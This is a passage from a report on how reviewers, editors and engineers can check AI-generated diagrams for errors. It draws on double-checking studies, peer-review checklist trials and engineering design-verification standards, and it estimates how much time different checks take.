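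Double checks aren't always independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that some nurses verify a drug separately, while others merely confirm what a colleague has told them, and a signed form looks the same in both cases. Only three of the 13 studies in the earlier review recorded whether and how the two kinds of check differed, so the disappointing results may partly reflect second checks that weren't independent. A colleague who reads a diagram with the claim list in hand is doing the weaker kind of check, so the list should stay hidden until the colleague has finished.

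Nurses also skip the second check when they are busy, keep getting interrupted, can't find a colleague or think the risk is low. Co-authors close to a deadline have most of the same reasons for skipping it. A colleague who does the check may try less hard after hearing that someone else has already looked.

### Checklists and named checkers

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials that tested whether a checklist improves peer review at journals. Some reviewers got an email asking them to check ten important items that authors often report poorly, and to request anything missing. In 243 published reports of clinical trials, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they hadn't. In 178 published trial protocols, the shares were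 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A randomised trial described in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* also found no significant benefit from suggesting a checklist to reviewers. Nobody asked the reviewers to return it, so some may never have used it. Adding a methods expert to the review did improve the papers.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), Blanco, Schroter and colleagues assigned one researcher who knew the reporting guideline to check eight items in 12 of 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. The researcher wrote specific requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the reviews. The revised manuscripts in this group adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the other group. The trial was small, and Blanco and colleagues had to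 estimate final scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected, but it suggests that a checklist works better when a particular person has to complete it and the authors receive the results.

All these trials measured whether papers described their methods fully, which is a different task from finding a reversed arrow. Still, the evidence suggests that a journal would gain little by adding "please check the figures" to its instructions for reviewers.

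In a survey of publishers' policies, Chen proposes a checklist for AI-made figures and a rule that a co-author verify each figure independently. The rule is sensible, but Chen hasn't tested it or the checklist. One checklist item is whether all labels, annotations and spatial relationships are right. A busy author could answer yes after a glance, which would be harder if the item were split into 20 separate claims.

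### A reviewer with ten minutes

Ten minutes is enough to read the JAK-STAT figure but not a dense one, so the reviewer should start with the figure that matters most to the paper's conclusion:

1. Cover the caption and spend about five minutes writing down ten of the figure's claims. Start with the line endings and any feedback loops, where a reversed or wrong sign is easy to miss.
2. Spend three minutes comparing these claims with the caption and the text. Look too for anything the caption promises but the figure doesn't show.
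3. Spend the last two minutes telling the editor which claims were wrong and which figures or parts of figures remain unchecked.

A spot check can find errors in a figure but can't rule them out. If five of a figure's 67 items are wrong and the reviewer picks ten at random, the sample has a 57% chance of including at least one wrong item. If only one item is wrong, the chance is 15%. Finding a single error is a good reason to send the whole figure back for a full check, but if all ten items are correct, the reviewer still knows little about the other 57.

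The reviewer's note about which figures they did not check may be the most useful part of the review, because an editor who receives no comments about a figure can't tell whether the reviewer approved it or never looked at it.

### An editor who has to assign responsibility

For each paper, the editor should name one person to check the figures and get that person's agreement before the review starts. Similarly, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) requires engineering projects to settle the design checker's responsibilities at the beginning. The checker could be a reviewer who knows the field. If no reviewer has time, a staff member can compare the figures with the authors' claim list, and a reviewer can confirm that the list is true.

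The editor's own part should take about ten minutes per paper:

- Ask the authors for the claim list, and for the code or editable file if there is one.
- Ask the named checker for a list of the figures they read and the faults they found.
- Don't accept the paper until the authors have answered every request about a figure.
- Have someone compare the final proof with the version that the checker approved.

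The third item would have stopped the rat paper.

Checking takes much more time than the editor's part. In the study by Blanco and colleagues, a researcher took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check eight items and write the requests. A figure checker might need less time, because a diagram is in one place, while the facts about a trial are scattered through the paper. But at 87 minutes each, 200 papers a year would take 290 hours, or about seven working weeks. A journal that can't spare that time could begin with figures whose authors disclose that AI drew them.

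### An engineering office

If a wrong drawing could injure someone, the office shouldn't let anyone build from a pixel image. Engineers should keep the design in a format that software can test, such as a netlist or a CAD file, and use AI-made pictures only to explain it. The claim list then becomes a list of requirements, each tied to a calculation or a clause in a standard. For example, a requirement might state that a pump has a relief valve with no shut-off valve between them.

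Someone other than the designer has to check the design. *Design Control*, by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, explains this rule to inspectors of US nuclear plants. The checker may work for the same organisation as the designer, and can review the design, repeat the calculation by another or simpler method, or test a prototype under the worst conditions the design must withstand. Later changes need controls as strict as those for the original design. PPPL also requires a different person to do the check, which must cover whether the design is technically sound, not just how well it is drawn.

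The amount of checking should depend on who could get hurt. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a now-superseded UK standard, sorts structures into four categories. A single span of less than five metres is normally in the lowest, while a movable bridge or any span over 50 metres is in the highest. Construction can't start until the approving authority has accepted the design certificates. For temporary works such as scaffolding, the contractor's own procedures are enough if a failure could affect only people under the contractor's control. Work that could affect the public usually needs approved certificates for both the design and the check.

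Another problem with AI drafting is that an engineer may see the drawing only when it is finished. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considers an engineer who used AI to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only cursorily. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board didn't object to AI drafting itself, but it judged the engineer's conduct unethical. Under the society's definition of responsible charge, an engineer has to direct the design from the start, set its limits and understand the result, not just review a drawing after someone else has prepared it.

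The engineer should write the requirements before the AI model drafts anything, and a different engineer should check the diagram independently. This might take half a day for a simple one-page drawing and could take weeks for a complex system.

These rules come from long practice, but none of these documents measures how many errors the checks catch. The rules also don't guarantee good designs. Lara and colleagues describe inspections in the early and mid-1990s that found widespread weaknesses in how some nuclear plants controlled their designs, including differences between the safety documents and the actual plants.

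Medical illustration relies on similar expert judgment. Illustrators commonly show a clinician or anatomist a rough sketch before the final rendering, when a misplaced vessel is still easy to move. Checking a sketch suits anatomy better than checking a claim list, because a list can't capture the shape of a ventricle. But an image model usually produces a finished picture without a sketch, so the anatomist has to check that instead. No trial seems to have measured how many errors this sort of review catches.

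### What has been tested on AI-made diagrams

Writing the claims before drawing is the best-tested step. In the *Sivia* study, figures were more accurate when the generator received a list of relations as well as a short brief. The comparison step also has some support, since human raters in that study checked thousands of required relations against AI-made figures. The raters knew which relations to look for, so the study doesn't show whether a colleague without the list would find more or fewer errors.

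When Chen and colleagues built the set of drawings behind SciGen-Verifier, they let one expert rewrite a faulty explanation or correction but kept the sample only if a second expert approved the new version. They discarded samples with ambiguities nobody could resolve. Checking a figure again after a correction follows the same principle, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the second expert caught.

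High agreement between two checkers doesn't show that they find errors. When pairs of reviewers decided which published figures to keep for the benchmark in *SciFig*, they agreed 92% of the time. Two people who each kept 95% of the figures at random would agree 90.5% of the time. A better test would be to plant known errors and count how many each checker finds.

The blind reading by a colleague, the ten-minute review and the named figure checker are all inferred from other fields. Two surveys of AI research tools suggest that, more generally, checking lags behind drawing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls the checks on whether AI-made figures are faithful to the data "weak and rarely closed". In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that AI can produce plausible research material faster than it can show that the material is correct, and conclude that researchers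 must keep responsibility for it.

### When to leave the diagram out

A second reading takes little time for the errors it prevents, provided it is independent. Reading the 20-claim figure again and comparing the two lists takes about 20 minutes, or 33 hours for 100 such figures. By the earlier calculation, this would leave about 17 fewer figures with errors, which works out to roughly two hours for each faulty figure avoided. Correcting a published paper would almost certainly take longer. If the second reader tends to miss the same errors as the first, and the share of figures without errors rises only to 82%, each faulty figure avoided takes about four hours.

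Dense figures take much longer. At the same pace, a 67-item figure would need five or six hours of work, and more than a quarter of such figures would still have an error after two good checks. An author can often save most of that time by splitting the figure or cutting it down to the relations the paper discusses. If the figure only repeats a paragraph of text, the author should probably leave it out, because eight clear sentences about JAK-STAT are easier to check than eight arrows.

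For a well-known pathway, it may be quicker to reuse a diagram that experts have already reviewed. WikiPathways, for example, lets anyone reuse its diagrams for free. The author still has to confirm that the diagram fits the paper and is up to date, which might take 15 minutes. The diagram should go into the paper unchanged, because the experts' review doesn't cover a version that an image model has restyled.
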